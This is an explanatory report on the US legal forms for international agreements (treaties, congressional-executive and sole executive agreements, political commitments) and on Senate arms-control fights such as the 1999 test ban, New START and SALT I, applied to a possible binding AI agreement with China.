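# US domestic political barriers to binding AI agreements with China

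## The four ways the United States can make an agreement

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Talks like these can end in a joint statement, a treaty or something in between. An American president has almost complete control over the negotiations, since executive officials draft the text and the president decides whether to sign it, but has less control after signing. The president cannot ratify a treaty until two thirds of the senators present have consented. Congress may have to pass a law before any American company must change what it does, and the next president may cancel the agreement. So even if China agrees to a binding AI agreement, a president who wants one may still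 be unable to put it into effect or make it last. The difficulty depends a good deal on the agreement's legal form, and American law and practice offer four forms.

### The Article II treaty

The Constitution sets out only one way for the federal government to make agreements with other countries. Under Article II, section 2, the president makes treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided that two thirds of the senators present concur. Executive officials negotiate and sign a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which gives their consent and lists any conditions. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must vote yes, so 34 can block a treaty. The House of Representatives has no vote. Ratification, the step that formally binds the country, is the president's act, although newspapers often attribute it to the Senate. Once the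 Senate consents, the president may ratify the treaty, usually by exchanging documents with the other government, or may decide not to.

The filibuster, the Senate practice under which most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, adds little here. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress, notes that the resolution is subject to the cloture rule, the Senate's rule for closing debate, but a treaty with 67 supporters already has the 60 votes needed to do so.

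Conditions can do more damage. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide that the same service wrote for members of Congress, describes the usual ones: reservations change what the United States owes, understandings set out how it interprets a clause, and declarations record the Senate's opinion on a related matter. The president cannot ratify without accepting them. Senators may also amend the text itself, but the other government must then agree to the new wording, and China could refuse. Britain agreed in 1795, when the Senate suspended the Jay Treaty's article on trade with the British West Indies.

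Presidents now make most binding international agreements as executive agreements, which skip the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the federal government concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties made up about 6 percent of the total. These counts come from The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, an extract from a draft that three law professors prepared for the American Law Institute. Treaties have since become rarer. Barack Obama sent the Senate only 38 treaties in eight years, and senators approved 15 of them in that time, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*.

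Such totals count a postal arrangement the same as a nuclear pact, so they overstate the decline for the most important agreements. Mulligan lists arms control among the subjects on which presidents have traditionally sought the Senate's consent in all or many cases, along with mutual defense, extradition, human rights and taxation.

### Binding abroad and binding at home

Ratification binds the United States as a state. If the United States breaks the treaty, it wrongs the other party, which can protest, retaliate or withdraw. Whether an American judge will enforce the treaty, or an American company must obey it, is a separate question. People who call for a "binding" AI agreement do not always make clear whether they mean binding on the state or enforceable within the country.

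The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but courts do not apply every treaty provision directly. A self-executing provision has the force of federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect. If a provision is non-self-executing, Congress must first pass implementing legislation, a domestic law that requires agencies and private parties to do what the treaty promises.

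The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), shows how much the two kinds of obligation can differ. In 1969 the United States ratified, with the Senate's consent, a convention giving arrested foreigners the right to contact their consulates and a protocol sending disputes about it to the International Court of Justice. In 2004 that court held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican nationals and had to review their convictions. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas for murder. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused, and the state's solicitor general, future US senator Ted Cruz, defended the refusal before the Supreme Court.

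Texas won. The majority accepted that the judgment created an international obligation for the United States, but held that judges could not enforce it. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice, and the majority read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. It also held that the president could not use a memorandum to make the judgment binding on Texas courts, because the job of turning a non-self-executing obligation into domestic law "falls to Congress, not the Executive". Bush could still seek compliance by other lawful means.

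The drafters of a treaty can try to avoid this problem by writing clauses that courts will treat as self-executing, but the Senate can consent on the understanding that a provision is not self-executing. Lower courts have also concluded that spending public money, raising taxes and creating crimes require an act of Congress, whatever the treaty's wording. A treaty that obliged the United States to punish companies for forbidden conduct would therefore need both houses to pass a bill, in addition to the Senate's consent.

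Congress, for example, passed a separate act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibitions to people inside the United States. Federal prosecutors later used the act against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that Congress had not meant the act to cover such a local crime. So even after Congress implements a treaty, what a private person must do depends on how American judges interpret the implementing statute.

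If Congress never passes the implementing law, the treaty still binds the United States, which may end up violating it. An agreement that requires only what existing statutes let agencies do avoids this problem, so negotiators have a strong reason to keep their promises within the executive branch's existing powers.

### The congressional-executive agreement

A president who cannot get 67 senators to approve a treaty can instead ask Congress to pass an ordinary law approving the deal, which is called a congressional-executive agreement. It needs a majority in each house and the president's signature. In the Senate, the filibuster usually raises the threshold to 60 votes, still seven fewer than a treaty needs when every senator votes. Unlike a treaty, it must also pass the House, so this route helps only a president who can win both chambers.

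Congress can authorize an agreement before it is negotiated or approve it afterward. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorized data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments in advance. The first Trump administration negotiated the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and Congress then approved it by statute in 2020. The practice dates to at least 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices.

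Such an agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, and it has the same domestic rank as a federal statute. It also has a practical advantage over a treaty, because a single bill can both approve the agreement and implement it. The Senate may consent to a treaty, but the two houses may then fail to agree on the implementing law.

Scholars have argued for decades over whether the congressional-executive agreement can replace the treaty for every subject. Some hold that the Constitution requires the Senate's two-thirds vote for any important agreement. John Yoo argues that Congress can approve agreements on matters within its own powers, such as foreign commerce, but that arms control and alliances have to go through the Senate as treaties. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defend the congressional-executive agreement as a complete alternative. The executive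 branch leans toward this broad view. The Justice Department concluded in a 1996 opinion that Congress can authorize the president to substantially modify obligations under an earlier treaty, "including an arms control treaty".

The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, and it may never do so. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question it could not decide. The State Department lists eight factors for choosing the form, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice with similar agreements and the preference of Congress. The president therefore makes the initial choice, and the main check on a bad one is the anger of senators who think they should have had a vote.

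### The sole executive agreement

The president can make some agreements alone, under the office's constitutional powers and without a vote in Congress. These agreements bind the United States under international law just as treaties do. Franklin Roosevelt's administration made one with the Soviet Union in 1933, taking over Soviet claims to Russian assets in the United States. Another, made in 1973, ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

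The huge number of executive agreements can give the impression that presidents bind the country alone every day. They do not. One study of the years 1946 to 1972, which The ALI Adviser cites, found that 88.3 percent of agreements rested at least partly on a statute and only 5.5 percent on presidential authority alone. (The remaining 6.2 percent rested on earlier treaties. That route is of no use here without a Senate-approved AI treaty to build on.)

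The limits of the president's own power to make agreements are uncertain. Article II makes the president commander in chief and gives him a role in receiving ambassadors, but it does not mention executive agreements. The Supreme Court has upheld them chiefly where presidents settled financial claims between Americans and foreign governments, a practice Congress had long not objected to. For harder cases, judges use a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. A president has the most power when acting with the authorization of Congress. Where Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain, and Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution gives Congress no say in the matter. A sole executive agreement that contradicted a recent statute would fall into this last category.

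Sole executive agreements are weak in domestic law. They can override state law, but courts have held that they give way to federal statutes on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress. A president can use one to promise what agencies already have the power to do, but would normally need a statute to impose a new duty on private companies.

Recent administrations have stretched the category. Obama's lawyers defended joining the Paris climate agreement partly on the theory that a president needs no specific authorization for an agreement he can carry out under existing law. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith object that every binding agreement needs a source of authority in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited Article II alone as the authority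 for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace.

### The political commitment

The last form, a political commitment, is a promise between governments that carries moral and diplomatic weight but creates no legal obligation. The best-known Cold War example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders, human rights and cooperation. The president can make such a promise without congressional approval, in a communiqué, a memorandum of understanding or a sentence at a press conference. Drafters have to word it carefully because, under its rules, the State Department generally presumes that an agreement is legally binding unless its text provides otherwise.

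A political commitment changes no American law, so companies can ignore it unless an agency uses its existing powers to act on it. Presidents have still used political commitments for major agreements, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Soon after Congress changed the reporting rules in 2022, Bradley, Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway observed that most of the consequential agreements of the previous three administrations were nonbinding.

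The Senate objected to the practice in 1969, when it passed a resolution stating that a national commitment, such as a promise to send troops, should come only from joint action by the president and Congress. The resolution was not legally binding, and Congress has never enacted the later bills that would have made it so.

### What Congress learns, and when

Congress has had more success demanding information. In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began to uncover military base and assistance agreements that the executive branch had concluded without telling Congress. This led to the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of an agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. The act covered only binding agreements, so a president could avoid scrutiny by making a political commitment instead.

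Congress closed much of that gap in December 2022 with an amendment in the yearly defense bill. Since September 2023 the secretary has had to report every month on binding agreements and on "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The second test lets the minority party trigger the reporting requirement on its own. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used it to seek the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary then supplied the texts. The department must also cite its legal authority for each agreement and publish most texts within 120 days. It must report binding agreements once they are signed,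 even if they are not yet in force, so Congress may have time to object.

The remaining gaps would matter for any security agreement with China. The reporting duty does not cover nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Cogan (2023), in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*, notes that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered this exemption necessary to get the amendment enacted. The act also requires officials to put legally binding oral agreements in writing, but it has no such explicit rule for nonbinding ones, and promises between two leaders at a summit are usually oral and nonbinding.

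Compliance has also been patchy. *International Commitments* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. For nonbinding instruments, the department used a single stock paragraph about the president's power to conduct diplomacy instead of giving a specific legal basis. It has since relied on the same power for a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and for a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* makes the basic objection that informing Congress is not the same as getting its consent. Even a prompt and complete report would not give Congress a vote.

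### The special rule for forces and armaments

Congress requires more than a report for agreements that limit U.S. forces or arms. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now section 2573 of title 22, forbids any action under that act "or any other Act" that would obligate the country to cut or cap its armaments or troops "in a militarily significant manner". The section, titled *Policy formulation* (2021) in the U.S. Code, makes exceptions only for steps taken through the president's treaty power under Article II or authorized by Congress through "further affirmative legislation". Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994. Before then, the rule covered reductions and limits of any size.

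On its face, the section rules out sole executive agreements for serious arms limits and leaves the treaty and the congressional-executive agreement. Many senators would prefer to leave only the treaty. When the Senate consented to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only under Article II. The Senate can use such a declaration to warn future presidents, but the declaration does not repeal the statute's second exception.

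A president could argue that the section does not cover political commitments, because they do not legally "obligate" anyone. A president who relied on the Constitution alone could also deny acting under any "Act". The section does not define armaments either, so it is unclear whether it covers limits on AI.

### Leaving an agreement

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The first treaties the United States ended were its four with France, which Congress terminated by statute in 1798. For most of the nineteenth century, presidents shared the decision with Congress, or sometimes with the Senate alone. In the twentieth century, presidents began to give notice of withdrawal on their own, and this became the normal practice.

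The main legal challenge to a president's withdrawing from a treaty on his own arose from relations with China. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter moved to end the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and members of Congress led by Senator Barry Goldwater sued to stop him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Four justices considered the dispute a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because the Senate as a body had not yet opposed the president. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the president has the power to recognize foreign governments. The outcome made it unlikely that a court would stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty on his own, though it did not establish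 that presidents may do so. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit by 32 members of Congress over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The executive branch has since gone further. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the president alone has the power to withdraw from treaties, and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on surveillance flights. Congress took the opposite position in the defense bill for 2024, which forbids a president to leave NATO without legislative approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* stresses that the department's opinion binds neither Congress nor the courts. A clause in a treaty with China that required the Senate's approval for withdrawal would raise the same dispute.

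The other forms raise fewer difficulties. A president can end a sole executive agreement or a political commitment alone, since a president made it without Congress. The statute behind a congressional-executive agreement may set terms for withdrawal, as the law on membership of the World Health Organization did by requiring a year's notice. The Justice Department maintained in 2018 that the president may withdraw alone if the statute doesn't address withdrawal. Some scholars disagreed in the case of NAFTA, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. Congress can also force a withdrawal, as it did in 1986 when it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto to order the end of an air services agreement with South Africa.

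Implementing legislation is harder to undo than the agreement it serves. A president who withdraws from an agreement cannot repeal a statute, so duties that Congress has written into law can stay in force after the withdrawal, unless Congress made them depend on the agreement. A later Congress can also block a treaty from being carried out domestically by passing a statute that conflicts with it, because American courts apply the newer statute. The United States would still be bound by the treaty under international law.

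| Form | Who must vote | Binds the United States abroad? | Effect at home | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present (67 if all vote) | Yes | Self-executing parts rank with federal statutes; the rest need implementing legislation | Alone, in modern practice; Congress disputes that its consent is never needed |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, with 60 votes usually needed in the Senate | Yes | Ranks with federal statutes; the approving law can include the rules that carry it out | Alone, according to the Justice Department, unless the statute restricts it |
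| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | Yes | Can override state law; gives way to federal statutes on matters assigned to Congress | Alone |
| Political commitment | Nobody | No | None, unless agencies act under existing powers | Alone, with no legal breach |

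## Two arms treaties in the Senate: the 1999 test ban and New START

Many senators hold that serious arms limits must come to them as treaties, so past arms votes are the best guide to what an AI treaty would face. For most of the nuclear age, arms agreements passed easily. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists 15 major arms agreements that the United States has signed with the Soviet Union or Russia, alone or with other countries, since 1945. Congress approved 13 of them, ten with fewer than ten senators opposed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the only one the Senate voted down, and New START drew more opposition than any other it approved. Both treaties are recent and came from Democratic presidents.

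### The test ban, 1999

The test ban treaty prohibits every nuclear test explosion, however small. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the committee had voted on two unrelated matters that the administration had not submitted, changes to a missile defense treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A chairman can hold up a treaty for years without any senator having to vote against it.

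Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) describes how Democrats pushed the Senate to take up the treaty. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business. By then the treaty's opponents were counting votes. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, argued against it at a lunch for Republican senators and in small briefings afterward. By the end of September, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, 44 Republicans had firmly committed to vote no, ten more than were needed to defeat the treaty.

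Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then surprised the Democrats by offering a quick vote, and they accepted rather than wait for the next Congress. Under the deal of October 1, the treaty skipped the committee and went to the floor for about 18 hours of debate. Each party's leaders could propose only one amendment to the resolution of ratification. Clinton had therefore given up most of his chance to win over doubtful senators by agreeing to conditions, as presidents usually do.

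Opponents of the test ban doubted that the United States could detect cheating. The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and for on-site inspections, but very small explosions are hard to detect. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, argued in *Lugar Opposes Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that the United States could not detect tests below a few kilotons and that a country could muffle larger ones in a mine or cave. He is the hardest opponent to dismiss, because he had fought for five earlier arms treaties. Defense Secretary William Cohen and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that tests too small to detect would be too small to matter militarily. An inspection needed the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and the suspected country could close off 50 square kilometers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast,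 an inspection goes ahead unless that convention's own council votes to stop it.

The other main objection concerned America's own weapons, whose radioactive materials decay. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992, and the administration planned to rely instead on computer simulation and laboratory experiments, a program that cost $4.5 billion a year and would not be complete until about 2010. Jon Kyl of Arizona opened the case against the treaty with a letter from six former defense secretaries, who wrote that confidence in the stockpile would "inevitably decline". In the same speech (Congressional Record, 1999), he cited a finding that about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment.

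The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters". They still supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded the program and the Senate adopted six safeguards. One safeguard was that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a weapon critical to deterrence.

Within days both parties' leaders knew the treaty would lose, and they looked for a way to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to ask for the delay and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked for the delay but refused to make the promise. A compromise between Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, collapsed because changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and a few conservatives, including Helms and Kyl, refused. On October 12, 62 senators signed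 a letter saying they would prefer to wait. The next day Lott moved to return to the treaty and won by 55 votes to 45. Every Republican voted with him, including Lugar and others who had signed the letter (Congressional Record 1999).

The Senate then defeated the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans voting yes and one Democrat answering "present". It was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty fell 19 votes short of two thirds and also lacked a simple majority, so Clinton could not have got it through by asking Congress for an ordinary law instead.

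Clinton blamed "partisan politics of the worst kind", while Lott said the treaty was unverifiable and flawed. The timing partly supports Clinton, since 44 senators had made up their minds before the October hearings began, and the hearings lasted only three days, against 23 for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the technical objections were serious. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a government summary of Republican statements, found that the treaty's opponents still supported the existing moratorium on tests. They would accept a policy that a president could reverse, but not this treaty's permanent legal duty.

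### New START, 2010

New START required much less of the United States. Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, but did not require either to destroy any warheads. The Senate had approved George W. Bush's similar Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 in 2003, even though that treaty had no inspection system of its own. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and seven former commanders of the nuclear forces all supported New START. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, few people had expected a fight.

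Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and Republicans had in effect authorized Kyl to negotiate for them. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl mainly demanded money to modernize nuclear weapons and the laboratories and factories behind them. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years when he submitted the treaty in May, and raised this to about $85 billion after Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* counted well over $100 billion more for missiles and bombers.

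On November 16 Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. A Senate aide told Arms Control Today that winning Republican votes would now take more concessions. Obama could not easily wait, because the new Congress would have more Republicans. Some senators objected to the haste. According to Global Issues' *Obama Scores Win with New START Ratification* (2010), Lindsey Graham of South Carolina complained that the vote could wait five more weeks. The White House kept its spending offer open and found another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, to vouch for the treaty. Five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty in a joint article.

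Missile defense was the other sticking point. Russian leaders had threatened to leave the treaty if the United States expanded its defenses, and Republicans feared that a future president would limit those defenses to keep Russia in. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Obama wrote to the Senate promising to carry out all four phases of his missile defense plan. Senators also added two amendments to the resolution of ratification, according to the arms control advocates Isaacs and Reif. Kyl's amendment sped up the modernization money, and one from Corker, John McCain and Joseph Lieberman rejected Russia's interpretation of the treaty's language on missile defense. Because the amendments did not change the treaty's text, Obama did not have to reopen the negotiations. The amendments appear to have helped. Johnny Isakson of Georgia, one of the Republicans who voted yes, thanked the committee's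 leaders in the Congressional Record (2010) for amendments that dealt with "the two contentious points".

The Senate consented to New START on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted yes and 26 voted no, and no Democrat opposed the treaty. Kyl voted no, although he had negotiated most of the concessions made to win Republican votes. With three senators absent, the treaty needed 65 votes, so it would have failed if seven of the thirteen Republicans who supported it had voted no.

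Obama's concession was smaller than the full $85 billion, because he agreed that the arsenal needed some modernization, though not as much as he ended up promising. The treaty lasted fifteen years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in 2021 for the five years that its text allowed, which required no new Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed no such agreement before the treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended the last binding limits on the two countries' strategic nuclear forces, while the US modernization program continues.

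### What a hard-line reputation is worth

Bush got his treaty ratified with almost no concessions, while Obama had to make them. An old saying holds that only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have gone to China. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive". They call the extra concessions a dove must make a ratification premium, and explain it with a formal model of a president, an ordinary senator and a senator who specializes in defense.

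Each of them weighs domestic consumption against an international prize that the two rival countries compete for. If *m* is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military and *r* is the rival's share, a person's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for use at home. The second is the American share of the prize, multiplied by *g*, the weight that the person gives it, which is high for hawks. Suppose that the rival spends 25 percent and the United States spends 30 percent. A dove with a *g* of 1 would ideally have the United States spend 25 percent, and a hawk with a *g* of 1.44 would have it spend 35 percent. The dove therefore wants to cut American spending even if the rival cuts nothing.

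Because of that preference, a dovish president might sign a treaty whether or not it is safe. In the model, the president and the specialist know whether the rival will keep its promises, but the ordinary senator does not. The senator can take a hawk's signature as proof that the treaty is safe, because a hawk would sign only if the rival were trustworthy. A dove's signature offers no such proof, so the senator waits for the specialist's endorsement, and the specialist, who is usually more hawkish than other senators, can demand something in return for it. The endorsement is still informative, because the specialist would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty and everyone can see how much the specialist received.

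The paper compares two pairs of agreements. One is Bush's treaty and Obama's. The other is Nixon's 1972 agreements, which passed easily, and SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. Carter courted Sam Nunn of Georgia, a hawkish Democrat who wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms instead of the 3 percent Carter proposed. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 percent on December 12. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. No concession could then persuade senators that Moscow was trustworthy, and Carter gave up on the vote.

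Four cases are too few to settle the matter. In both pairs the hawk was a Republican and the dove a Democrat, so Republican senators may have opposed Carter and Obama because of their party. Kreps and colleagues concede that partisan opposition is indistinguishable from hawkishness in their model. They also expect polarization to raise the premium. In their model, a hard-line reputation helps a president only up to a point. The most hawkish president signs nothing, because the smallest concession the rival would accept is more than he is willing to give.

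An experiment can separate reputation from party. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks used surveys to test whether American voters treat hawks more leniently than doves. They ran the main survey, which they had already described for general readers (Mattes and Weeks 2018), in April and May 2017. A representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about a fictional president in a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. The researchers randomly varied whether he was known as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents learned that he had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises, and the other half learned that he had changed nothing.

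Conciliation raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove more. When they learned that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they also came to see the hawk as more moderate.

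So a president known for toughness toward China should lose less public support for making a deal. The experiment did not test whether he could get one through the Senate, because its president acted without seeking anyone's consent. Real voters may also hardly notice a treaty. In a December 2010 Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START.

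The two teams applied their findings to Donald Trump in May 2018, before he met North Korea's leader, and reached different conclusions. Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation would probably help him at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, doubted that he was moderate enough to make the necessary concessions. They added that many Democratic voters would disapprove of any deal because it was his. The talks produced no treaty, so neither view was tested in the Senate.

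A hawk may also be a less attractive partner abroad. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, studied how Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ended the Cold War and how Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat made peace between Israel and Egypt. In each case an elected hawk could win voters' support for the deal, while his counterpart wanted to cooperate and was free to do so because he faced little or no check from voters. Goldfien chose two cases that succeeded, so the study cannot show how often such pairs fail. It suggests that a hard-line American president would make the most progress with a Chinese leader who already wanted an agreement.

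### What differs for AI

Nuclear treaties restrict weapons that the federal government owns and the president commands. Limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on private companies, which can lobby, sue and spend money on elections. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply to subjects such as trade, where interest groups brief Congress themselves. The president then has to offer concessions to more people and loses the advantage of knowing more than the senators. AI looks more like trade in this respect. Much of the expertise belongs to the companies that a treaty would restrict, and no body of officials has the standing on AI that the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories have on warheads.

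Concessions that could win senators' votes are also harder to find for an AI agreement. Obama could offer money for laboratories and missile defense because New START left both largely unrestricted. A president could offer senators more military AI or more government computing power, but the same chips and methods serve many purposes, so either offer might undo part of the agreement's limits. China might also object, whereas Moscow did not protest the spending that Carter and Obama promised. The model assumes that the rival will not react.

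The United States also has no history of arms control with China comparable to its history with Russia. By 2010, American and Russian inspectors had years of experience at each other's bases, and the two governments had been signing nuclear agreements for decades. The United States and China have never agreed on a treaty limiting their nuclear forces, so a senator who doubted China's word would have no record of inspections to consult.

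Verification would probably be the hardest part of an AI treaty to defend. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, yet the Senate rejected the test ban partly because its 321 monitoring stations might miss the smallest ones. Training an AI model produces no such signal. Satellites can spot a large data center but cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, often on company property, and the two governments have no agreed method for this. Lugar complained that the test ban made inspections too easy to block and that its parties had not agreed on what it banned. Both complaints would apply with more force to an AI treaty that left those points open.

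## Two ways around the two-thirds vote: the 1972 missile agreement and the Iran deal

A president who cannot count on 67 senators to approve a treaty can choose a form of agreement that needs fewer votes. In 1972 Richard Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve a five-year freeze on Soviet and American missile launchers by ordinary law, and the freeze ran its full term. In 2015 Barack Obama treated a nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, which needed no approval from Congress, and the United States left the deal less than three years later.

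### A missile freeze approved by both houses

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The Interim Agreement, which covered offensive missiles, froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles at the number each side already had or was building: 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. On submarines, it allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers and the United States up to 710. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the accord as "a holding action" to give negotiators time for a fuller agreement.

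Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses. In his letter submitting the texts, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended a joint resolution, which is a kind of ordinary law, for the Interim Agreement (Department of State 1972). His reasons were that the agreement was limited in scope and time and that a treaty with more complete limits was supposed to replace it.

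Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, went further and told reporters that the law did not require Congress to approve the Interim Agreement at all, and that Nixon only wanted its support. A reporter asked whether the act that created the disarmament agency required a vote, and Ziegler said it did not. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, said at the same briefing that the point "can be argued" (White House transcript, *Press Conference of Senator Hugh Scott and Congressman Gerald R. Ford*, 1972). Ford had the better case, because in 1972 the act still covered arms limits of any size and required either a treaty or a further law.

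Nixon did not need the easier route. Only two senators voted against the ABM Treaty in August. According to the roll-call database Voteview, the House passed the resolution on the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7 on August 18, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2 on September 14. The 88 Senate votes were 28 more than a treaty would have needed. The resolution also could not have protected the agreement from a hostile Senate minority, because the Interim Agreement's own terms allowed it to take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Thirty-four senators could therefore have stopped both by voting against the treaty.

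Ordinary laws were also harder to pass in 1972 than they are now, because until 1975 ending a filibuster took two thirds of the senators voting, the same share as a treaty. Debate on the resolution dragged on until the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, moved to close it. The list of that Congress's *Cloture Motions* records the vote as 76 to 15. A consumer protection bill failed in October 1972 with 55 senators for closing debate and 32 against. Today's lower threshold makes it easier for a president to get an agreement approved by ordinary law than it was for Nixon.

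### Jackson's terms for the next agreement

Nixon worried more about changes to the agreements than about losing the votes. That June, Rogers told him they should oppose any reservations "like hell", and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned that each one would mean renegotiating with Moscow. In the same conversation, transcribed in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, Nixon argued that the United States gave up nothing in the missile freeze because Congress would never have paid for a crash program to catch up with Soviet numbers. He added that officials could not say this in testimony.

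Even a president with Nixon's anti-communist record faced demands for new weapons in return for supporting the agreements, and the first came from his own cabinet. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Nixon wanted the weapons too, but he thought that linking them so directly to the agreements would start a fight with the Senate's doves.

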